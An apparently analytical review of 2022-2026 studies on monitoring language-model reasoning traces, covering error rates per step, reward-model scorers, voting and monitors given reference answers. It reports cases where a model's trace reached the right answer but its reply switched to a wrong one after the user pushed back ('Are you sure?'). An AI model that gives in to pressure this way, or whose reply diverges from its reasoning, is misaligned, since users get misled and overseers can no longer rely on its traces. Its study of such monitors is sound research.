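Lee and colleagues mapped 31 traces by hand and used Gemini models to map 1,260 more. These came from five models working on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and debate topics. For mathematics and science, Gemini also judged whether each reasoning step was correct. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of false steps had no path to an answer, 6.0% had a path to a correct answer and 14.4% had a path to a wrong one.

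The paper also states that 32.8% of the errors connected to an answer led to a correct one. Its other shares give 29.4%, or 6.0 / (6.0 + 14.4). The counts for each model and benchmark explain the difference.

| Model and benchmark | False steps | Unused | Fed a correct answer | Fed a wrong answer | Correct, as a share of connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% | 48.0% |
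| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% | 34.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% | 30.9% |
| Plain average of the six rows | | 79.5% | 6.0% | 14.5% | 32.8% |
| All false steps together | 8,134 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% | 34.9% |

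The 32.8% is the unweighted average of the last column, and the three main shares are within a tenth of a percentage point of unweighted averages. Such averages give a row with 61 errors as much weight as a row with 3,398. If each error counts once, 11.2% of errors fed into a wrong answer.

The finding that most errors go unused is fairly solid. When Lee and colleagues checked 30 unused errors by hand, the map had missed a connection in only 10% of them. When they had GPT-5.1 redo the maps for DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the unused share went from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that fed a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so the 14.4% figure depends heavily on which model draws the arrows. About a fifth of a sample of flagged errors were also not errors. The arrows show how the steps connect in the text, so testing whether the model used a step would require editing that step and rerunning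 the model.

Of the 30 unused errors, 40% were in an approach that the model abandoned, and the model corrected another third. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct statements rose from 64% to 84%. A monitor that flagged every false step would often interrupt a model that was about to fix the error.

False steps were often more likely to lead to a wrong answer in the two non-reasoning models than in the reasoning models. In Qwen2.5-32B's AIME solutions, 62.7% of false steps led to a wrong answer, as did 59.5% in DeepSeek-V3's GPQA solutions, but only 10.0% did in DeepSeek-V3's AIME solutions.

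### From false steps to failed traces

The 14.4% is a rate per false step. The chance that a trace containing a false step ends in a wrong answer can be much higher or lower.

Suppose four traces contain ten false steps each. In three of them, the model abandons nine of the false steps but bases a wrong answer on the tenth. In the fourth, it abandons all ten and gets the answer right. Then 3 of the 40 false steps (7.5%) led to a wrong answer, but 3 of the 4 traces (75%) failed.

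Suppose instead that one trace relies on 20 false steps to reach a wrong answer, while nine others each contain one false step and end correctly. Then 20 of the 29 false steps (69%) contribute to a wrong answer, but only 1 of the 10 traces fails.

The real traces may be closer to the first case. QwQ-32B wrote about 17 false steps per GPQA question, and on average about two of them contributed to a wrong answer. Those contributing steps could be spread over many failed traces or concentrated in a few, and we can't tell which from the rate per step. A monitor's designer needs to know how often traces with a false step fail, compared with traces without one. The ARBOR study partly addresses this, finding that traces containing a result that didn't follow had higher odds of ending in a wrong answer.

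### Traces that a program can check

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, provide the counts for whole traces, on problems where a program can check every step. The problems come from iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems that define quantities in terms of one another. In one of them, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts:

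- Ilea per manatee: 18
- Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- Salivary glands per manatee: 21
- Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
- Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

The program checks that the trace defines each quantity before using it, that each step uses exactly the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A trace would fail if it wrote 21 × 16 = 15, or if it used the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands to find the organs per manatee, even though both numbers are 21.

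Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, all with valid traces. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several levels. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
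| Wrong answers with an invalid trace | 59.2% | 80.8% | 93.7% |
| Invalid traces that ended in a wrong answer | 59.2% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| Valid traces that ended in a wrong answer | 0.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |

The main result is that the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% to 7.5% to 31.6% as problems grew deeper than any in training. These are the false-alarm rates for a monitor that flags every invalid trace. Invalid traces became more common, rising from 20% of all traces at 20 operations to 58% at 23, but about 68% of them ended in a wrong answer at both depths. Validity was still a strong predictor on the hardest problems, where invalid traces were about eleven times as likely as valid ones to end in a wrong answer.

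This is close to the best case for a monitor that checks steps, because the program has the full structure of the problem and could calculate the answer from it. A monitor without that structure would miss many errors. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, just over half looked fine on their own and failed only when compared with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity.

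The artificial arithmetic also made it easier to reach a right answer after a wrong step. In 377 traces, a step used the wrong quantity but the answer was still right. The substitution did not change the value in 234 of these, and a later multiplication by zero removed the error in another 119. Such coincidences are probably more common here than in ordinary mathematics, because there were only 23 possible values and zero was the answer to about 15% of problems. Right answers also follow wrong steps in less artificial work, such as physics solutions.

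Most of the traces that the program marked valid but that had wrong answers did contain a wrong step. The program checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. This kind of mistake accounts for all 20 of the valid traces with wrong answers at 15 operations and 124 of the 132 at 20 operations.

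### Training on scrambled and false traces

Validity can predict errors only in a model whose traces are sometimes valid. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces in which they had scrambled the tokens of the opening sentences. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, the model got 98.5% of answers right at 15 operations and 60.1% at 23, about the same as the original model. But none of its traces passed the validity check, so a monitor using that check would have flagged every answer.

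The content of the trace still mattered. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations fell to 74.9%. A model trained to answer without any trace scored 24.7%, so the readable part evidently helped.

Another model was trained on traces from unrelated problems. It answered 81.7% of problems with up to 15 operations correctly, compared with 87.6% for the model trained without traces. Many of these problems were short enough to solve without written steps, and the model trained on unrelated traces got only 19.9% right on problems with 15 operations.

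Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who took part in this work, also co-wrote *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a similar study of question answering. Each trace in the study gives the type of question and the facts needed to answer it, and a program can check both. One question is where else Morus Hasratyan worked while employed at Haigazian University. A correct trace identifies the relation as "during" and quotes the fact about the History Museum of Armenia. The researchers trained some models on correct traces and others on false ones, always with the correct answer. After training on false traces, a small Llama model cited a fact about the Royal Air Force College and then gave the correct answer, "History Museum of Armenia".

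| Final answers correct | Trained on correct traces | Trained on false traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, overlapping events | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web search questions | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, simple stories | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlapping events | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |

No kind of training consistently gave the best results. The results show that a model can learn to give right answers after false traces, but they are weak evidence about ordinary reasoning models, because cross-entropy training rewards a model for reproducing its examples, and these examples paired false traces with right answers. Bhambri and colleagues also tested the models trained on false traces for an association between trace accuracy and answer accuracy. They found no significant association and concluded that the two were independent.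 The lack of a significant association doesn't establish independence, and the training had deliberately broken the link between them.

The paper's most quoted figure is that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. As worded, this is a share of all problems, including those where the trace was wrong, so it isn't the chance that a correct trace leads to a correct answer. The paper also reports that correct traces led to wrong answers in up to 94.8% of the web search samples for a Llama model. It presents this figure as a share of all samples, but that can't be right, because the model answered about a third of them correctly.

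Drawing on work of this kind, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that readers shouldn't assume a correct trace and a correct answer go together. Training usually rewards a model for its final answer, with no guarantee that the trace is correct. They accept that intermediate tokens improve performance, but they object to calling them "reasoning" or "thinking" because the words encourage false confidence.

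The argument is a good objection to treating a plausible trace as proof that the answer is correct. It is a weaker objection to using traces to estimate risk, which requires only a correlation between trace validity and answer correctness. That correlation was strong for the iGSM model trained on valid traces. The two results may not carry over to current reasoning models, which are much larger and learn to write their traces differently. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from small models on synthetic problems.

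### Wrong answers that the trace doesn't explain

A monitor that checks steps also fails when the answer is wrong but no step explains why. Dai and Fan (2026) found many such cases with a simple task in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They showed 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. Most models counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items.

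Dai and Fan examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them (62%), the answer couldn't be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a method without doing any counting. Others contradicted the answer, broke off, or gave a number first and then "confirmed" it. One model gave a wrong count for 37 items after a trace that mentioned several checks but showed no work.

Missing work in a trace can warn of a wrong answer even when no false step has been found, but it isn't conclusive. Of 80 correct answers beyond the models' usual limits, 30 came from traces with no actual count. One model stopped counting at 93, wrote that it would settle on 198, and was right. The classification relied on a language model, and some providers supply a paraphrase of the trace, which may omit work the model did. Counting identical items is also unusually hard to write down, because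 a note made partway through can't be matched to its place in the row, so the 62% shouldn't be taken as typical of mathematics or code.

A model can also reach the right answer in its trace and then give a wrong one in its reply. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models questions and then challenged their answers eight times, using doubt, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions, but no new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C for a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options in its trace and reached C again, but answered D in its reply.

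On 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B changed a right answer to a wrong one in 67 cases. In 34 of them (50.7%), the trace still reached the right answer at the first such change. With reasoning mode off, the working was still correct in 23 of 179 cases (12.8%). Reasoning cut the cases in which the working also went wrong from 156 to 33, while those with correct working rose only from 23 to 34. These counts suggest that the share rose mostly because the model gave in less often, which is less alarming than Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer.

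The gap was smaller on GSM8K, where the trace was still right in 8 of 25 changes (32%), perhaps because the answer to an arithmetic problem is the last step of the working. The results for other models rest on 9 to 21 changes each, too few for firm conclusions. A second language model, GPT-4o, confirmed the reading of the trace in 86 of 100 cases where the trace was right and the reply wrong, and found no clear conclusion in 13 others.

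Checking the steps could not predict these errors, but a monitor could compare the trace's conclusion with the reply before the user sees it. Correcting the reply is harder. Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its reply to match the trace whenever the two disagreed. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of the rewritten replies but turned 56% from right to wrong, lowering overall accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. They attribute the failure to traces that discussed the user's wrong option as well as the right one.

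### Correct answers lost through further reasoning

Sometimes a model reaches the right answer but then abandons it or never gives it in the reply. In 140 of the 697 failed counting traces, the model kept recounting in nearly identical passes until it ran out of tokens. In some of these, it had reached the correct count and then abandoned it. In another 55, the model's answer was missing from the reply.

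A higher token limit didn't reliably help. Dai and Fan raised it from 8,192 to 32,768 for 16 models that had run out, and eight still used all of it on rows of only 40 to 100 items. In an extreme case, turning on reasoning roughly halved the length one Gemma model could count, from 83 items to about 40. Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, the median change in counting ability was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

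Among traces beyond the models' usual limits, the median length was about 2,100 reasoning tokens for correct answers, 2,700 for wrong numbers, and 6,400 when the model gave no number. A monitor could stop the run when it detects repeated recounting, perhaps keeping the most common count so far. But repetition alone is weak evidence of failure in other tasks, since rechecking an unchanged result was associated with correct answers in the ARBOR data.

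Asking for more reasoning after an alarm carries the same danger. Sun and colleagues requested an extra step, and it made some correct solutions wrong.

### Early errors and late corrections

Although models discard most of their false steps, errors near the beginning seem to be harder to escape. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found that the first step has a disproportionate influence on the final answer, and that errors there can make the later reasoning much worse. Lee and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that when a model checks a complete solution, it usually just repeats its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Corrections made along the way, by contrast, happen soon after the doubtful step, before the model has built a whole solution on it.

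This fits with Zhu and colleagues' finding that errors start early in failed traces. They studied only failures and looked for the cause, whereas Lee and colleagues took all false steps and checked whether the final answer was wrong. Most false steps can be harmless even if most failures begin with an early false step.

A monitor may be unable to tell a harmless error from a fatal one when the model writes it, because only the following steps show whether the model corrects the error or builds on it. Waiting for those steps before raising an alarm should prevent many false alarms, but it would also shorten the lead time. In the coding runs in *Failure as a Process*, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, so even a short wait would often be too long.

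## Choosing among solutions by their steps or by their answers

A monitor can also choose among several complete solutions to the same problem. In a best-of-N experiment, a model writes N solutions to each problem, a scorer picks one, and researchers compare that solution's final answer with the reference answer. If scorers trained to judge steps pick correct answers more often than scorers trained only on final answers, judging the steps was worth the effort.

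The difficulty of the question can't explain a gain here, as it could for most of the probe results, because all N solutions answer the same question. Length or style could still influence the scores.

### How the scorers learn

Both kinds of scorer are usually language models that researchers train further on labeled solutions. An outcome reward model learns from outcome supervision, where the label depends only on the final answer. A process reward model learns from process supervision, where each step has its own label. In the earlier ten-step example, where the model wrote 12 × 15 = 170 in step 4, outcome supervision labels the whole solution wrong, while process supervision labels steps 1 to 3 correct and step 4 wrong.

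A process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and researchers usually combine these into one score by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Suppose one solution has five steps that score 0.95 each and another has ten that score 0.97 each. The products are 0.77 and 0.74, so multiplying favors the shorter solution, while taking the lowest score favors the longer one. The choice made little difference in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), where multiplying led to 78.2% correct answers and taking the lowest led to 77.6%. Both methods are still in use, as in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026).

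Step labels are expensive because people have to read the solutions. Math-Shepherd, a cheaper method, restarts the model from each step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. But this measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is true, and models often recover from false steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

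### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, for both the model that wrote the solutions and the scorer. One version of the model learned from human-written solutions. Another was given five worked examples and then learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem. Human raters then checked solutions with right answers for faulty steps.

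| Model learned from | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

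Learning from written solutions barely changed the share of wrong answers but greatly reduced the share of faulty steps. Changing only the scorer, as in the last two rows, made little difference to either share. The raters disagreed so much that the 4.4% figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3%.

The difference may be small partly because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. The process reward model also started from the trained outcome reward model and was then trained on only 1,560 solutions with step labels, so the two models had much in common.

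Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People labeled about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems by a model based on GPT-4. For each of 500 test problems, the model wrote 1,860 solutions. The process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, more than the outcome reward model or majority voting did, and its advantage grew with the number of solutions. It also did best on recent exams that the model couldn't have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question:

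| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Majority vote | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 71.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 49.1% | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 61.3% | 72.9% |

The outcome reward model lost to a simple vote on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead came entirely from the contests.

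The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, using the large process reward model to label them. Scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on answer labels at every amount of data. But a few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, which may explain why the two kinds of labels gave nearly equal results in 2022.

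A scorer can also do worse with more solutions to choose from, because there are more chances that a wrong one will get a high score. This happened to the outcome reward model on the easiest problems. The process reward model did not get worse there, but it could still miss subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution used 5 favorable cases out of 30, but there are 10, because Bob has two balls of the right color to choose from. The scorer accepted the resulting answer of 1/6 instead of the correct 1/3.

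### Finding the first wrong step

A scorer can pick good solutions without knowing where the bad ones go wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, tested this ability directly. Their benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked it as sound. The benchmark's F1 score combines *a*, the share of faulty solutions where a checker finds the exact step, and *b*, the share of sound solutions it accepts:

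F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that accepts everything scores 0. The best process reward model scored 56.5%, and Math-Shepherd's scored 31.5%. General models that wrote out a critique often did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9%, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9%.

As with the iGSM problems, the share of right answers with a faulty step rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH and 32.2% and 51.8% on the olympiad-level sets. A perfect step checker would therefore raise a false alarm on about half of the right answers in the hardest set. These solutions came from pre-2025 Qwen and Llama models, and the rates may differ for current reasoning models.

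In 2026, researchers were still using ProcessBench to compare small trained scorers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a scorer trained without step labels that beat a language model used as a judge by 8 to 14 percentage points. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that the strongest scorer in its comparison was trained with large-scale step supervision.

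*Hard2Verify* (2025) and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) are harder tests for stronger checkers. The first uses frontier models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, many of which have no single final answer to compare. In the second, a trained verifier reads each advanced proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight readings. The verifier scored 82.1 on the benchmark's F1 measure, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. Repeated reading catches more errors, but false alarms accumulate over the readings as they do over the steps of a trace.

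Verifiers can judge agents' work very accurately. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a verifier based on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.96 when judging whether agents had met the criteria for their tasks. But about five in six of those criteria concerned outcomes, so the score is mostly evidence about checking results.

### Majority voting and shared mistakes

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks the most common final answer and ignores the steps. It needs no training and can work very well. In the 2022 study, the model trained on written solutions had an error rate of 41.1%, which majority voting cut to 22.3%. Any method that uses the steps should have to beat majority voting with the same amount of compute.

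Voting works when wrong solutions reach different answers, but it can fail when many of them make the same mistake. Suppose an adult ticket costs $12, a child's ticket costs $4 less, and the question is what two adults and three children pay. The right answer is 2 × 12 + 3 × 8 = $48. A model that reads "$4 less" as "$4" gets 2 × 12 + 3 × 4 = $36. If seven of ten solutions make this mistake and the rest are right, the vote picks $36. At that rate, adding more solutions makes the vote less accurate, since a single solution is right 30% of the time but a vote over hundreds would almost never be right.

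A process reward model could help if it detected the misreading. Suppose it gives the right solutions 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.4. Picking the solution with the highest score gives $48. But researchers often add up the scores for each answer, and then $36 has the higher total, 2.8 to 2.4. The arithmetic is correct even in the wrong solutions, so a scorer that checks only arithmetic wouldn't help.

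In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.38, below the 78.54 of a single call, because the runs often misread a scene in the same way. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. The same paper cites a study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, in which 60% of the errors recurred in at least 80% of a question's rewordings. Agreement among a strong model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

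Reasoning may add to the problem. Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and found that two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Giving more weight to confident solutions didn't beat plain voting in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, after correction for the number of tests. One measure of confidence, the probability the model gave its answer, predicted right answers with reasoning off but wrong answers with it on.

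### Rewriting the end of a trace

One can also test a solution by having the model rewrite part of it. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each trace after 75% of its tokens and had the model finish it a second time. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model reached the same answer again more often when the original answer was right than when it was wrong. On olympiad-level science problems, gpt-oss-120B repeated 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. For one smaller model, the gap was only 45.0% to 37.5%.

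The method gives more weight to answers that come back. Suppose a problem has only two candidate answers, a share *p* of the first attempts is right, and right and wrong answers come back at rates *c* and *w*. If the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same weight and they cancel out. With many attempts, the right answer therefore wins if:

p·c > (1 − p)·w

At gpt-oss-120B's rates, the right answer wins if more than about 25% of attempts are right, compared with more than 50% under plain voting. In the ticket problem, three of the ten solutions are right, which would be enough at these rates. But the misreading comes early in the trace, so the rewritten ending would probably repeat it. If wrong answers came back 60% of the time, $36 would win again.

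When Iwase and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, their signal had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, typically around 0.7. Weighted voting came close to the best accuracy of plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer, even counting the tokens in the rewritten endings. The method helped little where single attempts were already nearly as accurate as a vote.

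### Testing a trace on an altered question

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, looked for errors that leave no false statement in the trace. About two thirds of the wrong GSM8K traces by Llama-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, contained no false equation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, Janet eats three and bakes with four, and the rest sell for $2 each. The model wrote:

- 16 × 3 = 48
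- 48 − 3 = 45
- 45 − 4 = 41
- 2 × 41 = 82

Every equation is true, but the first doesn't belong in the problem, and the right answer is $18. Hegde's method turns the trace into a small program with the question's numbers as variables. It then changes one of them and compares the program's result with the model's answer to the altered question. At a price of $5, the program gives 205, but the model answered 450. The mismatch refutes the trace, and a match would have supported it. The method doesn't need the right answer, which is 45 at the new price.

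Hegde could test 847 first attempts this way:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 241 |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 606 |
| Total | 268 | 579 | 847 |

The test refuted 83.6% of the wrong traces (484 of 579), but also 45.5% of the right ones (122 of 268). The likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is:

(484/579) / (122/268) = 0.836 / 0.455 = 1.84

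A refutation multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 1.84. Before the test, those odds were 579 to 268, or 2.16 to 1. A refutation raised them to 3.97 to 1, which raised the probability of a wrong answer from 68% to 80%. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the same ratio would raise that probability only to 17%. Support multiplies the odds of a right answer by 3.32, so the test is better for confirming an answer than for rejecting one.

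Even these ratios may partly reflect how hard the questions are, because Hegde tested one trace per question, and a model that struggles with a question will probably struggle with the altered version too. A stronger model might produce fewer false refutations, as Hegde expects, but it might also misread the altered question in the same way, and the test would then support a wrong trace.

Hegde also had the model retry the answers flagged by a separate detector, which checked traces mainly for internal consistency. The retries corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers but made 74.6% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, retrying raises accuracy only if more than 86% of the flagged answers are wrong (74.6 / (12.3 + 74.6)). The detector's share was slightly more, at 87.6%, and retrying gave a net gain of eight right answers in 1,319 questions. Retrying answers flagged by refutations would lower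 accuracy, because only 80% of those are wrong.

### Choosing before the solutions are finished

Most of these methods need finished solutions, so their gains don't measure lead time. A best-of-N scorer also picks a solution even when all N are wrong, without flagging the error. Uesato and colleagues did use their scores to flag likely errors, withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest scores, which cut the error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%. But this compares answers to different problems, so the scorer may have withheld answers to the hard problems. They also tried choosing among candidate steps during the solution, and the error rate was one to two percentage points higher than when they chose among complete solutions.

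Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, tested both late and early selection using activations. They divided each trace into blocks of 500 tokens and averaged the activations in each block, which gives a path of points h₁ to h_N in each layer. They then computed three measures and averaged them across layers:

- Net change is the distance from h₁ to h_N, divided by the number of blocks.
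- Cumulative change is the total length of the path.
- Aligned change is how closely each move along the path points in the direction from h₁ to h_N.

Traces with right answers tended to have more net change, less cumulative change and better alignment, so their paths were more direct. In the late test, the model wrote up to five solutions, stopping at the first whose measure passed a threshold. If none passed, a vote among the five decided the answer. Compared with always voting among five solutions, this method raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points and cut token use by an average of 48% and by up to 70%. About half of the accuracy gain came from one model on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The token savings came from writing fewer solutions, since each accepted solution was already complete.

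In the early test, five attempts ran in parallel for 2,000 tokens. A classifier then used net and cumulative change to pick one to continue, and the other four stopped. This method beat a vote over five complete solutions in seven of nine model-benchmark combinations, with 49% to 72% fewer tokens. The result is some evidence that attempts at the same problem differ early. Bulut's rebuilt probe failed to detect such differences after four tokens or at later points.

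The margins were small, however. On AIME 2025, each model gained one or two problems, and the main results don't include a randomly chosen attempt for comparison. Vilas and colleagues also didn't mark where the failed attempts went wrong, so the choice may have come after the first errors, even though it came before the final answers.

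## Monitors shown the answer, the trace or both

A monitor that reads a complete solution can both check the argument and judge whether the final answer looks right, and its score mixes the two. Researchers can separate them by giving the same monitor different information about the same solution, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did with difficult physics problems in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*.

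### The physics solutions and their labels

The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues kept physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer, which is harder to guess than a multiple-choice option. They reviewed 99 questions closely and judged the benchmark's answer incorrect or unphysical in 16 of them. They then set some questions aside for a pilot and dropped others that were badly posed, which left 79. They corrected the reference answers to 14 of these.

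GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions with no planted errors. The models wrote these solutions for a reader, so they are probably tidier than raw reasoning traces and contain fewer abandoned approaches.

Each solution got two labels, one for whether the final answer was correct and one for the first false step. Omitting a proof or abandoning an approach didn't count as an error, but a false equation did, even if the model corrected it later. For example, if step 2 uses 2R in a problem about a body dropped from a height R, the first error is in step 2, even if an unrelated mistake in step 7 determines the final number.

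Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labeled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels and proposed its own, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements between the physicists and the models without seeing which side had proposed which label. On the solutions both had labeled, the physicists and models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether there was any error. When both named a first false step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The labels are therefore much more reliable for judging whether a solution fails than for locating its first false step.

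In the end, 130 solutions had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer despite a false step. Most of the errors in these 24 were harmless:

- Eight were in a branch that the model abandoned, or the model corrected them.
- Seven were in side remarks that the answer didn't need.
- Seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that didn't change the result. In one, the model included an extra factor of 1 or −1 in two places, and the two copies cancelled.
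- Two were in the argument for the answer itself. One of these questions asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player mutes the bridge. The model argued that an amplitude goes down, which is a different quantity, and answered "down". The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass.

### How well the monitors did without a reference answer

Eight language models acted as monitors. In the basic condition, each read the problem and the whole solution, decided whether the solution had an error, and named the first false step. The table gives the share of the 107 faulty solutions and of the 130 sound ones that each monitor flagged.

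| Monitor | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 0.528 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 0.844 |

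Balanced accuracy averaged 0.637, but that average doesn't describe any of the monitors well. Three were close to chance, while Anthropic's Fable 5 found nearly three quarters of the faulty solutions with very few false alarms. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall in the table only because it flagged almost every solution.

These scores count a flag on any of the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a false step as a success. When predicting wrong final answers, such a flag is a false alarm. The published averages imply that the monitors flagged about 65% of the solutions with wrong answers and 37% of those with right answers. Their average balanced accuracy at predicting wrong answers is therefore about 0.64, so the choice of target hardly matters here.

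### What a trusted answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors the reference answer in several ways. One version presented it as an unverified suggestion. Another presented it as known to be correct, with a warning that a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. In a third, the monitor gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the answer and could revise the verdict. In a separate condition, the monitor saw one step at a time and never saw the reference answer.

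| What the monitor saw | Mean balanced accuracy | Share of faulty solutions where it named the exact first error |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and whole solution | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Also an unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Also a trusted answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Trusted answer, after a first verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |
| Problem and one step at a time | 0.614 | 0.196 |

Showing monitors the trusted answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but almost all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers. Recall on those solutions rose by 29.9 percentage points, to about 95%. Even Qwen3-32B, which was near chance without the answer, flagged 96.2% of them, compared with 98.8% for Fable 5. A monitor can flag these solutions without following the physics, because a solution that ends in the wrong answer must contain a mistake.

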